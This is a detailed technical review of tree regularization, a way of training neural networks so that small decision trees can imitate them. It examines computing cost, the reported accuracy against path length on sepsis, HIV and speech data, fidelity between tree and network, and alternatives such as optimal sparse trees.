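Most of the extra time goes into training the surrogates. One full update takes 27 seconds for the single-tree method and 46 seconds for the regional one, compared with 2.4 seconds for a whole epoch of training with L2. Wu and colleagues say the method is "not computationally expensive", but that depends on how often the surrogates need updating. The regional method would add about 1.9 seconds per epoch and take less than twice as long as L2 if they were updated every 25 epochs, but about 20 times as long if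 they were updated every epoch. On the bank-marketing data, Wu and colleagues updated them every 50 gradient steps, with 128 customers per batch, which meant several updates per epoch.

Training the surrogates for different regions in parallel saves time. With many regions, one can also retrain only a random selection of the surrogates each time. Wu and colleagues also suggest learning which regions to prioritize.

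Fitting the trees takes little time, though probably more than Wu and colleagues report. They give a time of 15.3 microseconds for a tree with 1,000 examples and ten features, but they may have meant milliseconds. Just sorting the examples by each feature takes about 100,000 comparisons, more than an ordinary processor core can do in 15.3 microseconds.

### How far the surrogate scales

Wu and colleagues report that the method works for networks with hundreds of units, which they consider enough for many healthcare problems. The largest HIV network has 54,700 weights. The image network in the 2021 article has about 149,000, most of them connecting its 1,024 pixels to the first layer. For that experiment, they used a surrogate with three hidden layers and retrained it every epoch. The surrogate's first layer has 128 units, so that layer alone contains about 19 million weights.

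This design becomes impractical for larger networks. For a network with a billion weights, even the 25-unit surrogate would have 25 billion weights in its first layer. Each training example is a full copy of the target network's weights, so 100 examples would take about 400 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. They would also cover an even smaller share of the possible directions in weight space.

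The tree regularization papers all use the network's weights as the surrogate's input, so the input grows with the network. A surrogate could instead take a sample of the network's predictions for the reference inputs. Its input would then stay the same size however large the network became, and it would give the same estimate for two networks that differ only in the order of their units.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that tree regularization also lacks theoretical guarantees comparable to the known mathematical properties of L1 and L2, because it relies on the surrogate's predictions. They argue that frequent retraining makes up for this in practice. If the target network's weights suddenly jump, the estimates may be poor for a while, but the next round of retraining will include the new weights and mixtures made from them. This limits how long an error can last, but it doesn't ensure that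 the target network will recover from the steps it took in the meantime. In the runs with large learning rates, the network could end up with a trivial boundary.

### Short trees without a surrogate

Schaaf and colleagues object that training two interdependent networks takes a lot of time and careful tuning. Their alternative, L1-orthogonal regularization, never fits a tree during training. It is a formula that one can compute directly from the weights:

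$$\lambda_1 \sum_l \lVert \mathbf{W}_l \rVert_1 + \lambda_{\text{orth}} \sum_l \lVert \mathbf{W}_l^{\top}\mathbf{W}_l - \mathbf{I} \rVert_1.$$

Here $\mathbf{W}_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$, with one column per unit, $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix, and the double bars mean the sum of absolute values. The first term is the ordinary L1 penalty. The second term is zero when every unit's weight vector has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others.

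Each unit in the first layer draws a straight boundary through the input space. If a unit has only one nonzero weight, its boundary depends on one feature, like a test in a decision tree. The L1 term pushes units towards having a single nonzero weight. But on its own it might leave many units with nearly parallel boundaries, which would make the network less capable. The orthogonal term pushes the units to use different features.

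With two units and two features, the two terms work like this:

| Weight vectors of the two units | L1 term | Orthogonal term |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0): same feature | 2 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71): slanted | 2.83 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1): one feature each | 2 | 0 |

Of these three pairs, only the last does well on both terms, and it is the easiest for a small tree to imitate. The argument is weaker when a layer has more units than inputs. The parabola network's first layer has 100 units but only two inputs, and no more than two vectors in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so the orthogonal term can't reach zero. This may partly explain why the method did relatively poorly on that problem.

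Schaaf and colleagues report that their penalty gives simpler trees with higher fidelity than the other regularizers across their datasets, which range from 150 to 100,000 examples and from 4 to 50 features. Their comparison with tree regularization is hard to interpret, though, because tree regularization's poor results on most of these datasets could be due to the method or to the tuning. They followed the 2017 version, so they probably didn't have the benefit of mixtures and fixed seeds. Either way, the poor results support their complaint that the surrogate is difficult to use, and theirs appears to be the only outside test of it so far.

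Their own method has two penalty strengths to tune, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_{\text{orth}}$. It also does not directly control the path length, because its penalty depends only on the weights. Like L1 and L2, this penalty can change when the network's predictions do not.

Another option is to make the tree itself smooth. In the "soft" trees of *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017), each node sends an input down both branches with certain probabilities, so small changes to a node produce small changes in the output and the tree has a gradient. But the gradient almost vanishes when a node sends nearly everything down one branch. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty that encourages each node to use both branches equally, and they got the best results by halving its strength at each level down. This penalty conflicts with lowering the APL, which is lowest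 when many inputs leave after the first test. A person simulating a soft tree would also have to track probabilities along several paths instead of following one.

More recent work combines trees and networks for other purposes. *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (2025) presents a smooth penalty that can remove whole groups of weights. In one experiment, each group was a tree in a network that predicts by combining 500 small trees. On a wine dataset, the penalty left fewer than five trees, with very similar error. This makes the model much smaller but doesn't shorten the path through any remaining tree.

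*TreePIN²* (2026) reverses the usual order by starting with a fitted decision tree. It sets a network's initial weights so that the units reproduce softened versions of the tree's tests and paths, and the output layer starts from the predictions at the leaves. Training then adjusts all the weights together. There is no penalty on path length, so nothing keeps the network close to the original tree. Simulating the trained network would require distilling a new tree, which could be much longer than the original.

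## Accuracy against path length on sepsis, HIV and speech data

Wu and colleagues (2018) ran their main experiments on sequences, such as a patient's hourly measurements. The target network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which reads a sequence one step at a time. Each of its units keeps a number, called its state, that carries information from earlier steps to later ones.

At every step, a unit computes a candidate for its new state from the current input and the previous states of all the units. It then mixes the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$ with its own old state $h_{t-1}$:

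$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde{h}_t.$$

At each step, the network computes an update gate $z_t$ between 0 and 1. If the old state is 0.8 and the candidate is −0.5, a gate of 0.1 keeps most of the old state and gives a new state of 0.67, while a gate of 0.9 replaces most of it and gives −0.37. A second gate, the reset gate, controls how much the previous states influence the candidate. To make a prediction, the network takes a weighted sum of the states and turns it into a probability.

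The two gates and the candidate each have separate weights for every input and unit, so the 100-unit sepsis network has 41,400 weights. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need almost five days to process one hour of a patient's stay.

### The data

| Task | Sequences | One step | Features | Outcomes | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 11,786 patients | 1 hour | 35 | 5 | 15 |
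| HIV | 53,236 patients | 4–6 months | 40 | 15 | 14 |
| Speech | 6,303 recordings | a brief slice of sound | 26 | 1 | 614 |
| Signal-and-noise | 100 synthetic sequences | 1 time step | 14 | 1 | 50 |

The sepsis records come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients, and include vital signs and lab results. A single network predicts all five outcomes at every hour: death in hospital, death within 90 days, mechanical ventilation, and two outcomes for the median and maximum dose of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

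The HIV records come from the EuResist database. The outcomes include whether a therapy pushes the virus below the detection limit, whether the patient's count of CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV attacks) falls dangerously low, and whether the patient has trouble taking the drugs as prescribed. The TIMIT speech data contain sentences read by 630 speakers of American English. The network must decide at each moment whether the sound is a stop, a consonant such as "b" or "g" made by blocking the flow of air.

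The reported size of the sepsis test set is probably a typo. Wu and colleagues list 7,070 patients for training, 1,769 for validation and 294 for testing, which leaves 2,653 patients unaccounted for. Adding them to the test set would bring it to 2,947, a quarter of the total, so 294 is probably missing its last digit. The 2021 article repeats the figure of 294. The test set's size affects how precise the reported AUCs are. If half the test patients were positive and each counted as one example, an AUC near 0.87 would have a standard error of about 0.02 with 294 patients and 0.007 with 2,947.

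The signal-and-noise task is the synthetic one, and Wu and colleagues wrote its true rule. Seven of its features come from a process that determines the label, and the other seven come from an unrelated process. Each process moves at random between five hidden states, and its current state determines how likely each of its features is to be on.

Because the rule is known, one can estimate the three-test tree's accuracy. The tree predicts yes when the first and fourth features are on and the fifth is off. Of the 710 inputs with the first and fourth features on, 123 also have the fifth on. Only the second hidden state can produce all three, and it turns the fifth feature on half the time. So about 123 of the tree's 587 yes predictions probably also come from the second state, and these are wrong. The other 464 are right, but they are only about half of the roughly 928 inputs whose true label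 is yes. The tree therefore correctly classifies 50% of the positives and 97% of the negatives. For a model that only outputs yes or no, the AUC is the average of those two shares, about 0.73.

The networks reach much higher AUCs on this task, often above 0.9, because they give probabilities and can use earlier steps. All the AUCs below are for the networks, so a person who follows a distilled tree may predict less accurately than the network.

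### The published curves

Wu and colleagues trained GRUs at many strengths of L1, L2 and tree regularization, and plotted each network's AUC against its path length. They added plain decision trees, trained directly on the true labels with different leaf sizes. When the path lengths are short, the tree-regularized networks usually have the highest AUC:

| Outcome | Path lengths | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|
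| Sepsis | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Speech | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 |
| HIV, low CD4 count | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 |
| HIV, trouble taking the drugs | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 |

A gain of 0.1 is large for a medical model. On the last outcome, every method did poorly at shorter path lengths. On the synthetic task, tree regularization reached an AUC of about 0.9 at a path length of 10, while L1 and L2 needed a path length of more than 25 to reach it. Combining L1 and L2 in one penalty gave the same results as using them separately.

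In the 2021 article, Wu and colleagues give different ranges for the same experiments, with gains of 0.05 to 0.15 at path lengths of 20 to 30 for both sepsis and speech. The earlier ranges fit the sepsis plots better, since the ventilation curve ends at a path length of about 12.5.

The curves leave out two simple alternatives, logistic regression and smaller GRUs. The appendix has figures for both.

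### What the listed path lengths count

For sepsis and HIV, each path length in the appendix is a sum over the trees for several outcomes, so a total of 50 for the five sepsis outcomes means an average of 10 per outcome. These totals are not comparable with the path lengths on the curves, which are for one outcome at a time.

The figures also can't be average numbers of tests. The tree in the synthetic task has 14 on-off features, and a path never needs to test one twice because the first test settles its value, so no path can be longer than 14. Yet Wu and colleagues list a path length of 29.4 for the plain decision tree and 37.1 for an unpenalized GRU with 20 units. The 22.5 for the 20-unit network at λ = 7,000 also exceeds this limit. Comparing it with the three-test tree's 1.63, which is based on a count of actual tests, is therefore misleading.

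The printed trees confirm the mismatch. In the ventilation tree for λ = 2,000, 67,874 of the 100,852 hourly records reach a leaf after one test, 25,959 after three, and the rest after four to six, so the APL is 1.79. Adding the APLs of the trees for the other four outcomes gives a total of 9.6, but the table lists 48.2. A caption in the appendix gives λ = 800 for these trees, but that doesn't explain the gap, because the totals listed for the nearest λ values on either side are 54.2 and 48.2. The printed speech tree for λ = 500 has no path longer than seven tests, but the table lists an average of 28.4.

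It is unclear what the tables measure instead. The appendix says that path length is "also called 'node count'", but the five sepsis trees have 36 tests, or 77 nodes including the leaves, and neither number matches the tables. The tables might refer to larger trees with a lower minimum leaf size, which could explain the sepsis and speech figures but not the synthetic ones. The listed values fall as λ rises, so they probably track tree size in some way and can serve as a rough ranking, but a listed path length of 28 should not be read as 28 questions.

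Another apparent mistake in the printed sepsis trees is that their "on" and "off" outputs are swapped. The ventilation tree starts with the Glasgow Coma Scale, on which a fully alert patient scores 15. It outputs "off" for all records with a score below 14, and "on" for most alert patients getting little extra oxygen. Doctors would expect the reverse. Similarly, the tree for death within 90 days outputs "on" for 94% of records, including nearly all of those with good kidney function. Swapping the outputs makes the direction of the tests sensible in all five trees. Someone who simulated the trees as printed would probably get the opposite of the network's prediction in most cases.

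### The cost in accuracy on sepsis

The abstract of the 2018 paper claims that tree regularization makes models easier to simulate "without sacrificing predictive power". The appendix makes it possible to check this. For mechanical ventilation, it gives the following results:

| Model | AUC for ventilation | Listed path length, all five outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, 100 units, no penalty | 0.878 | 94.2 |
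| GRU, 100 units, λ = 70 | 0.881 | 61.0 |
| GRU, 100 units, λ = 300 | 0.868 | 54.2 |
| GRU, 100 units, λ = 2,000 | 0.834 | 48.2 |
| GRU, 100 units, λ = 5,000 | 0.675 | 26.1 |
| GRU, 100 units, λ = 8,000 | 0.503 | 13.4 |
| Plain decision tree | 0.851 | 76.2 |
| Logistic regression | 0.824 | 32.5 |
| GRU, 15 units, no penalty | 0.891 | 61.0 |
| GRU, 5 units, no penalty | 0.880 | 45.4 |

The claim holds for moderate penalties. At λ = 70, the listed path length is about a third shorter than without a penalty, and the AUC is slightly higher for all five outcomes. At λ = 300, the network is still more accurate than the plain decision tree and has a shorter path length.

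It doesn't hold for strong penalties. At λ = 2,000, the strength the main text gives for the printed trees, the AUC for ventilation is 0.045 lower than without a penalty. If the test set had 2,947 patients, a drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The network is also less accurate than the plain tree at this strength, though its listed path length is lower too. At λ = 5,000, its AUC is 0.15 below that of logistic regression, with a slightly lower path length. At λ = 8,000, the network does no better than chance.

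Logistic regression also compares better than its path length of 32.5 suggests, because that figure describes the decision trees that imitate it. A person could simulate the model without a tree by multiplying each of the 35 measurements by its weight and adding up the results, which is tedious but takes minutes.

Tree regularization does worse against small GRUs. A five-unit GRU with no penalty has a higher AUC on every outcome, and a lower listed path length, than the 100-unit network at λ = 2,000. A 15-unit GRU has almost the same path length as the 100-unit network at λ = 70 and a higher AUC on all five outcomes. On these data, choosing a smaller network worked better than training a large one with the tree penalty, and it needs no surrogate.

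One reason is that 100 units are too many for this task. Among the unpenalized GRUs, the one with 30 units has the highest AUC for ventilation (0.893) and for death in hospital (0.760, compared with 0.733 for 100 units). The larger networks probably overfit, and a moderate tree penalty seems to partly correct this. On sepsis, none of the penalized 100-unit GRUs matches the plain 10-unit GRU's AUC of 0.889 for ventilation, so the GRU results there contradict Wu and colleagues' conclusion that larger models with regularization tended to perform best.

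Tree regularization might still help a small network. The appendix lists penalized GRUs of only one size for sepsis, so it doesn't show what the penalty would do to a network with 15 units. The table also has no figures for L1 and L2, so it can't be used to check the gains over them in the published curves.

### HIV and speech

The method does better on the HIV data. These are the results for predicting a low CD4 count, again with path lengths summed over several outcomes:

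| Model | AUC for low CD4 count | Listed path length, summed |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, 100 units, no penalty | 0.698 | 67.2 |
| GRU, 100 units, λ = 0.01 | 0.705 | 91.0 |
| GRU, 100 units, λ = 70 | 0.741 | 69.0 |
| GRU, 100 units, λ = 300 | 0.726 | 54.1 |
| GRU, 100 units, λ = 2,000 | 0.634 | 49.8 |
| GRU, 100 units, λ = 5,000 | 0.614 | 23.9 |
| GRU, 100 units, λ = 8,000 | 0.500 | 7.4 |
| GRU, 25 units, no penalty | 0.707 | 60.1 |
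| Plain decision tree | 0.594 | 62.2 |
| Logistic regression | 0.574 | 38.9 |

At λ = 300, the penalized network has both a higher AUC and a lower path length than the unpenalized network, the plain tree and the 25-unit GRU. Even at λ = 5,000, it is more accurate than the plain tree and logistic regression and has a much lower path length than either. These results are the best evidence in the appendix that a penalized network can be simpler than a plain tree and still predict better.

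The AUC starts to drop abruptly between λ = 300 and λ = 2,000, falling by 0.09 while the path length falls by only four. For predicting death, however, the AUC is 0.822 without a penalty and 0.817 at λ = 2,000. It drops to 0.758 at λ = 5,000, about the same as the plain tree's 0.760. At λ = 300, the network is more accurate than the 25-unit GRU for CD4 count and death, but less accurate for therapy success and trouble taking the drugs.

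The second row of the table suggests that the path lengths are noisy. A penalty of λ = 0.01 should hardly affect training, but the listed path length is 91.0, compared with 67.2 for no penalty. If two nearly identical training setups can differ by 24, differences of four or five mean little. The appendix gives one figure for each setting and doesn't report how much it varies between runs.

Speech has a single outcome, so its path lengths are not sums over outcomes. The unpenalized 75-unit GRU has an AUC of 0.962 and a listed path length of 69.0. At λ = 500, the AUC falls by 0.06 to 0.900 and the path length falls to 28.4. Both are still better than the plain decision tree's AUC of 0.867 and path length of 59.2. Slightly stronger penalties reduce the AUC much more. Raising λ from 700 to 800 lowers the path length from 25.1 to 22.7 and the AUC from 0.863 to 0.747, which is below the 0.775 that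 logistic regression reaches with a path length of 23.5.

Small networks are strong competitors here too. An unpenalized GRU with one unit and 86 weights reaches 0.917 at a path length of 42.6, while the penalized 75-unit network reaches 0.891 at 40.1. But no unpenalized GRU in the table has a path length below 42, so tree regularization provides models in the 25 to 30 range that shrinking the network does not.

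Together, the tables support a weaker claim than the abstract's. A moderate penalty can often shrink a large network's tree with little or no loss of AUC, but a strong penalty lowers AUC substantially. On sepsis, using a smaller network gives a better balance of AUC and tree size than penalizing a large one.

### Repeated runs and later comparisons

A distilled tree would be a poor basis for trust if retraining the network produced a different one. In the ten runs on the synthetic task, seven gave the same three-test tree. The text gives λ = 7,000 for these runs, while the captions give λ = 1,000. Wu and colleagues report that the trees from repeated sepsis runs were similarly stable, differing by perhaps a few nodes, but they don't show those trees.

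As a contrast, they show three trees from runs at λ = 0.01, which start with the third, fifth and second features. The second and third features are useless for predicting the label, since they are on half the time in every hidden state. The networks also predict yes far too often, for 1,851, 4,012 and 1,457 of the 5,000 inputs, when only about 930 are labeled yes. They seem to have learned the task badly, so their trees may vary partly because of poor training and not only because of the weak penalty. A fairer contrast would use unpenalized networks that predict well.

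The 2021 article reprints the 2018 results on sepsis, HIV and speech without adding newer baselines. Tree regularization mostly failed to shorten the paths in an outside test by Schaaf and colleagues, which adds to the doubt about how well the gains carry over to other data and other people's tuning.

### Adding a hidden Markov model

Wu and colleagues also tried a hybrid, the GRU-HMM, to reduce how much the GRU has to model. A hidden Markov model makes a prediction and the GRU corrects it. The tree penalty applies only to the correction.

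A hidden Markov model assumes that a patient is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states, each with its own typical measurements, and moves between them with fixed probabilities. Because the states are hidden, the model computes a probability for each one and updates these probabilities at every step.

Suppose there are two states, stable and worsening, and the model gives a patient an 80% chance of being stable. Each hour, the patient stays in the same state with probability 0.9. Before the next measurement, the chance of being stable is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the chance of worsening is 0.26. If the nurse then records a low blood pressure, which is four times as likely in the worsening state, the odds of stable to worsening become 0.74 to 1.04 (4 × 0.26), so the chance of worsening is now 58%. A logistic regression turns these probabilities into a prediction, such as whether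 the patient will need a ventilator.

Like the GRU, this model has a memory, but it consists of probabilities for a list of states, and a person can look up what each state's typical patient is like. Wu and colleagues therefore consider the model interpretable. They add the GRU because a few discrete states may not capture everything that matters.

Their main reported result is that the hybrid needs a path length of only 28 to reach an AUC of 0.88 on ventilation, while a GRU with the same number of states needs 60. In the tables, a hybrid with 50 Markov states and 50 GRU units reaches 0.881 at λ = 7,000 with a path length of 27.8, and a 100-unit GRU reaches the same AUC at λ = 70 with a path length of 61.0. Both path lengths are totals for all five outcomes, although the text presents them as path lengths for ventilation alone. The plotted curves for ventilation end at path lengths of about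 12.5 for the GRU and 10 for the hybrid.

A GRU also doesn't need a path length of 60 to reach that AUC, since the unpenalized five-unit network has an AUC of 0.880 at 45.4. The hybrid's path length is still lower, but the comparison is unfair for a more basic reason: the hybrid's distilled trees imitate only the GRU's correction, so the work of following the Markov model counts as zero. At λ = 9,000, the correction vanishes and the hybrid has a path length of 0, even though a person would still have to follow the Markov model to make its predictions. When Wu and colleagues measured a 50-state Markov model by itself, fitting trees to its predictions as they did for every other model, they listed a total path length of 66.3.

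Simulating the 50-state model by hand would be slow. Updating the probabilities takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 multiplications for every hour of a patient's stay, or about seven hours of work at ten seconds each. The person would also have to calculate how likely each of the 35 measurements is in each state, which adds 1,750 calculations.

Much of the hybrid's accuracy also comes from its Markov part, which the path length leaves out. Without the correction, its AUC for ventilation is 0.826, and the correction raises this to 0.881. On speech, the Markov part alone gets 0.913, and a correction with a listed path length of 10.1 raises it to 0.929. These useful improvements suggest that a GRU can have a much simpler tree when another model does most of the predicting.

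The hybrid's HIV results are less reliable. Its AUCs for a low CD4 count reach 0.891, far above the best penalized GRU's 0.741. But someone probably copied the wrong column, because these AUCs match the sepsis table's AUCs for ventilation to four decimal places at five of the seven penalty strengths and differ in only one digit at the other two.

The synthetic task suits the hybrid particularly well because a hidden Markov model generated the data. With five Markov states and 15 GRU units, the hybrid reaches an AUC of 0.954 at a listed path length of 1.9, compared with 0.936 for the Markov model alone. The GRU needs to add only a small correction, because the true rule combines the hidden state, which the Markov model estimates, with one feature that the GRU receives directly. A doctor could understand a model like this as "the patient is probably in state 1, and the first feature is on",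 but she would still need a computer to estimate the state.

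## Whether following the tree means following the network

A person who steps through a distilled tree is simulating the tree, but the network makes the predictions, and almost all the published AUCs are for the network. If the two disagree about a patient, a doctor can follow every step correctly and still reach a different answer from the network's.

Wu and colleagues measure this gap by fidelity, the share of test examples on which the two agree:

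| Data | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.81 (death in hospital), 0.88 (death within 90 days), 0.90 (ventilation), 0.92 and 0.93 (median and maximum vasopressor dose) |
| HIV | 0.84 (low CD4 count), 0.88 (therapy success), 0.90 (trouble taking the drugs), 0.93 (death), 0.93 (AIDS onset) |
| Speech | 0.85 |
| Signal-and-noise | 0.88 |
| Regional trees | 0.876 (wine), 0.881 (telescope signals), 0.892 (bank marketing), 0.897 (HIV), 0.900 (critical care), 0.910 (incomes) |

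In 2018, Wu and colleagues concluded that the tree's paths would be "trustworthy in a majority of cases". That is true, but a majority is a weak standard for a medical tool. With a fidelity of 0.81 and one prediction for each of 1,000 patients, the tree and the network agree on about 814 patients and disagree on about 186.

The sepsis network makes a prediction every hour, and the average patient's record covers 15 hours. For almost three of those hours, the tree's prediction differs from the network's. If the disagreements fell at random, only about 5% of patients would have none in 15 hours. They probably cluster in certain patients, so the real share should be higher.

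Fidelity doesn't measure how accurate the tree is. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the network correctly classifies 800 of the 1,000 patients. If it is right in all 186 disagreements, the tree correctly classifies 614. If it is right in half of them, the tree also gets 800, and if it is wrong in all of them, the tree gets 986.

The 2018 and 2020 papers don't give the distilled trees' own accuracy. The 2021 article plots it for one task, predicting the use of vasopressors, without listing the numbers. Wu and colleagues report that the distilled trees match the network closely under strong penalties and less well under weak ones.

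Even a tree with perfect fidelity wouldn't have the network's AUC, because fidelity compares answers after the cutoff, while AUC depends on how the model ranks patients. The three-test tree from the synthetic task matched its network on every input, but its AUC is well below what networks often reach on that task.

### How agreement can flatter a tree

Two models that mostly predict "no" will often agree, even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose each predicts "yes" for 5% of patients, independently of the other. They agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of patients. But out of 1,000 patients, the first model predicts "yes" for 50, and the second predicts "yes" for only two or three of those 50.

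The fidelity figures come without the share of yes answers, so one can't correct them for this. The printed sepsis trees do allow a check, because each leaf lists how many times the network gave each answer. These trees imitate a network with 100 units, while the sepsis fidelities above are for 50 units, and the counts seem to come from the training records. Adding up the leaves gives the following:

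| Outcome | Network's rarer answer, out of 100,852 records | Agreement of a tree with no tests | Agreement of the printed tree | Rarer answers the printed tree misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 35,299 | 65.0% | 97.6% | 3% |
| Ventilation | 14,985 | 85.1% | 98.0% | 10% |
| Death within 90 days | 6,458 | 93.6% | 97.9% | 17% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | 1,609 | 98.4% | 99.0% | 36% |

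The vasopressor tree agrees with the network more often than the other three trees do, but it misses the largest share of the network's rarer answers. Its four tests improve agreement by only 0.6 percentage points over a tree that gives everyone the same answer. The tree for death in hospital imitates the network best by far, even though its agreement is the lowest.

All four printed trees agree with their network much more often than the published fidelities suggest, possibly because they were trained with a strong penalty. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* reports that a high penalty brings fidelity near 1 but lowers accuracy, and the penalty used for these trees had already lowered the network's AUC. The published fidelities are given without λ or the path length, so it is unclear how short a tree with a fidelity of 0.81 was.

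Some of the HIV trees seem to follow the network much less closely, assuming that the numbers in their leaves are also counts of the network's predictions. The printed tree for trouble taking the drugs would then agree with the network on 64% of 73,885 records, although its listed fidelity is 0.90. Two-thirds of the records end up in a single leaf, where the network would have predicted one outcome 27,262 times and the other 21,472 times.

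Wu and colleagues also printed separate trees for different groups of HIV patients. The one labelled "Mid Mortality" has nine tests and ten leaves. The same answer is in the majority at every leaf, so a person who follows the tree always reaches that answer. The tree agrees with 86% of the listed answers and misses all 10,079 of the rarer ones. The leaves still give useful estimates of risk, since the rarer answer's share ranges from 5% to 33% across them, but fidelity doesn't measure this.

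### Where the disagreements fall

None of the tree regularization papers describes which patients the tree and the network disagree about, but the leaf counts partly show this for the ventilation tree. In that tree, 95% of records reach a leaf where the network made the same prediction for every record. All the disagreements are in the other 5%, where the tree differs from the network on 39% of records.

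Most of that 5% are records of alert patients who are getting a moderate amount of extra oxygen and taking more than 19 breaths a minute. Doctors may also find these patients hard to judge, because they are conscious but working to breathe.

The vasopressor tree differs from the network on patients with too much acid in their blood, a systolic blood pressure below 111 and a score below 11 on the Glasgow Coma Scale. The two differ on 36% of these patients' records. These records make up less than 3% of the total, so they hardly affect the average, but the patients are among the sickest in the data.

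A hospital could use these counts to decide when doctors should check the network's answer. A doctor who reaches a leaf with 12,674 answers on one side and none on the other has good reason to think the network agrees with the tree, but she should check at a leaf split 885 to 541.

A tree of any size will sometimes disagree with a sequence network, because the tree uses only the current hour's readings. Suppose one patient's blood pressure has been steady at 100 all day and another's has just fallen from 140 to 100. If their other current readings are the same, the tree must give both patients the same prediction, but the network can treat them differently. Adding features such as the change over the past six hours would give the tree some of this history.

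### Whether perfect agreement would be better

Wu and colleagues argue that a fidelity of 1 is "in some sense" undesirable, because they hope the network can do better on examples that are hard for a small tree. *Regional Tree Regularization* describes the ideal model as one that disagrees with its tree a small portion of the time.

If the goal is accuracy, siding with the network whenever it disagrees with the tree is reasonable only if the network is right in most of the disagreements, and the papers don't report whether it is. Even a network that is usefully more accurate than the tree can be wrong in many of them. Suppose the network's predictions are correct for 30 more patients in 1,000 than the tree's. With 186 disagreements, the network must be right in 108 and wrong in 78, so a doctor who always sided with it would be wrong in 42% of them.

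The argument is weaker if the goal is auditing. If the network departs from the tree mainly on hard cases, a person can follow its reasoning only on the easy ones. The vasopressor tree fits this pattern. A doctor rarely needs help to see that a stable patient doesn't need the drug. She would want to check the prediction for a barely conscious patient with low blood pressure, but for such patients the tree's prediction differs from the network's more than a third of the time.

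Wu and colleagues also point out that a user can run both models and take more care when they differ. This is easy and sensible, but it only detects the problem. When the models differ, the tree shows how to reach an answer that the network did not give. In an online discussion of the 2018 paper, one reader asked what to do if something goes wrong in one of the 10–15% of cases where the tree and the network disagree, and the person who wrote the post had no good answer.

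If a hospital sends a doctor every case on which the tree and the network disagree, the network does little more than identify those cases. In the others, the tree alone would have given the same answer.

The tree and the network can also agree without relying on the same features. Suppose the tree predicts ventilation from a low coma score and the network predicts it from a fast breathing rate. They will agree on every patient who has both. But if a doctor asks what would happen with a normal coma score, the tree's prediction would change and the network's might not. Using the tree to audit the network in this way requires the two to agree on patients who aren't in the data.

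A stronger penalty or a larger tree can raise fidelity, but a stronger penalty lowers accuracy and a larger tree is harder for people to simulate. In the 2019 preprint, Wu and colleagues say that they had been "fortunate" so far and that there is little guarantee that a small, faithful tree exists. They say that a requirement such as a minimum fidelity of 0.95 might be impossible to meet, and none of the fidelities they report is that high.

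### The case for using a tree outright

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument against this kind of arrangement in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it, while any other explanation would sometimes be wrong about what the model does. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. She concluded that users who can't trust the explanation can't trust the model either.

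Rudin was mainly criticizing explanations fitted to models that had already been trained. Tree regularization brings the network closer to its tree, which should make the explanation wrong less often. But most of the fidelities above are at or below 0.90, so her objection still applies.

By contrast, one of the regional trees could replace the network for a hospital that needs only a yes-or-no answer. For patients with high scores for organ failure, the printed ventilation tree tests only whether the coma score is below about 13. Wu and colleagues list 11,903 records in this group, and the tree matches the network on every one.

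Rudin also disputed that accuracy requires complexity. She wrote that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. Part of her reasoning resembles the assumption behind tree regularization that at least one of many equally accurate models may be simple. But she would look for a small tree directly.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) developed this idea in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. They found that different learning algorithms tended to reach similar accuracy when a large share of the possible models were nearly as good as the best one. Such a large share makes a simple, accurate model more likely to exist, but doesn't guarantee one for any particular dataset.

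Looking for the tree directly has also become more practical. The standard algorithm is greedy, so it picks the best test at each node without looking ahead. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of two features is on, and all four combinations are equally common. Testing either feature first leaves both groups evenly split, so neither test lowers the Gini impurity from 0.5. The algorithm may then choose an irrelevant feature that happens to score slightly better. Yet a tree with three tests, which checks one feature and then the other on both branches, is always right.

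Optimal sparse tree methods search for the tree that minimizes

$$\text{share of wrong answers} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}.$$

With λ = 0.01, the three-test tree above has four leaves and scores 0 + 0.04 = 0.04, while a tree with no tests scores 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, find the best tree without trying every one. They calculate limits on how well whole families of trees could score and discard the families that can't contain the best tree. If the search finishes, it proves that no other tree has a better score.

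The main drawback is computing time. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) reduced it in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* by searching carefully near the top of the tree and greedily near the leaves. They report that this is orders of magnitude faster than fully optimal methods, with negligible loss in performance.

Wu and colleagues compared their networks with greedy trees, so some of the advantage they found over plain trees might disappear against an optimal tree of the same size. An optimal tree would still lack the patient's history unless someone added it as features, so it may not match the networks on the sepsis and HIV sequences.

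### The case for keeping the network

The main argument for the network is that it predicts better. In the 2019 preprint, Wu and colleagues write that networks trained with regional tree regularization reach much higher AUCs than decision trees trained separately for each region, at equal path length. The final article leaves out this sentence and reports that the two perform about the same under strong penalties.

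The comparison also takes AUC from the network and path length from the distilled tree, so the two figures describe different models. For the plain decision tree, both figures describe the model that a person would follow.

The vasopressor plot in the 2021 article allows a fairer comparison because it includes the AUC of the distilled trees themselves. Wu and colleagues find that these trees reach higher performance at shorter path lengths than greedy trees trained on the raw data, especially at medium path lengths. This is only one task, but it suggests that training a network first can produce a better small tree.

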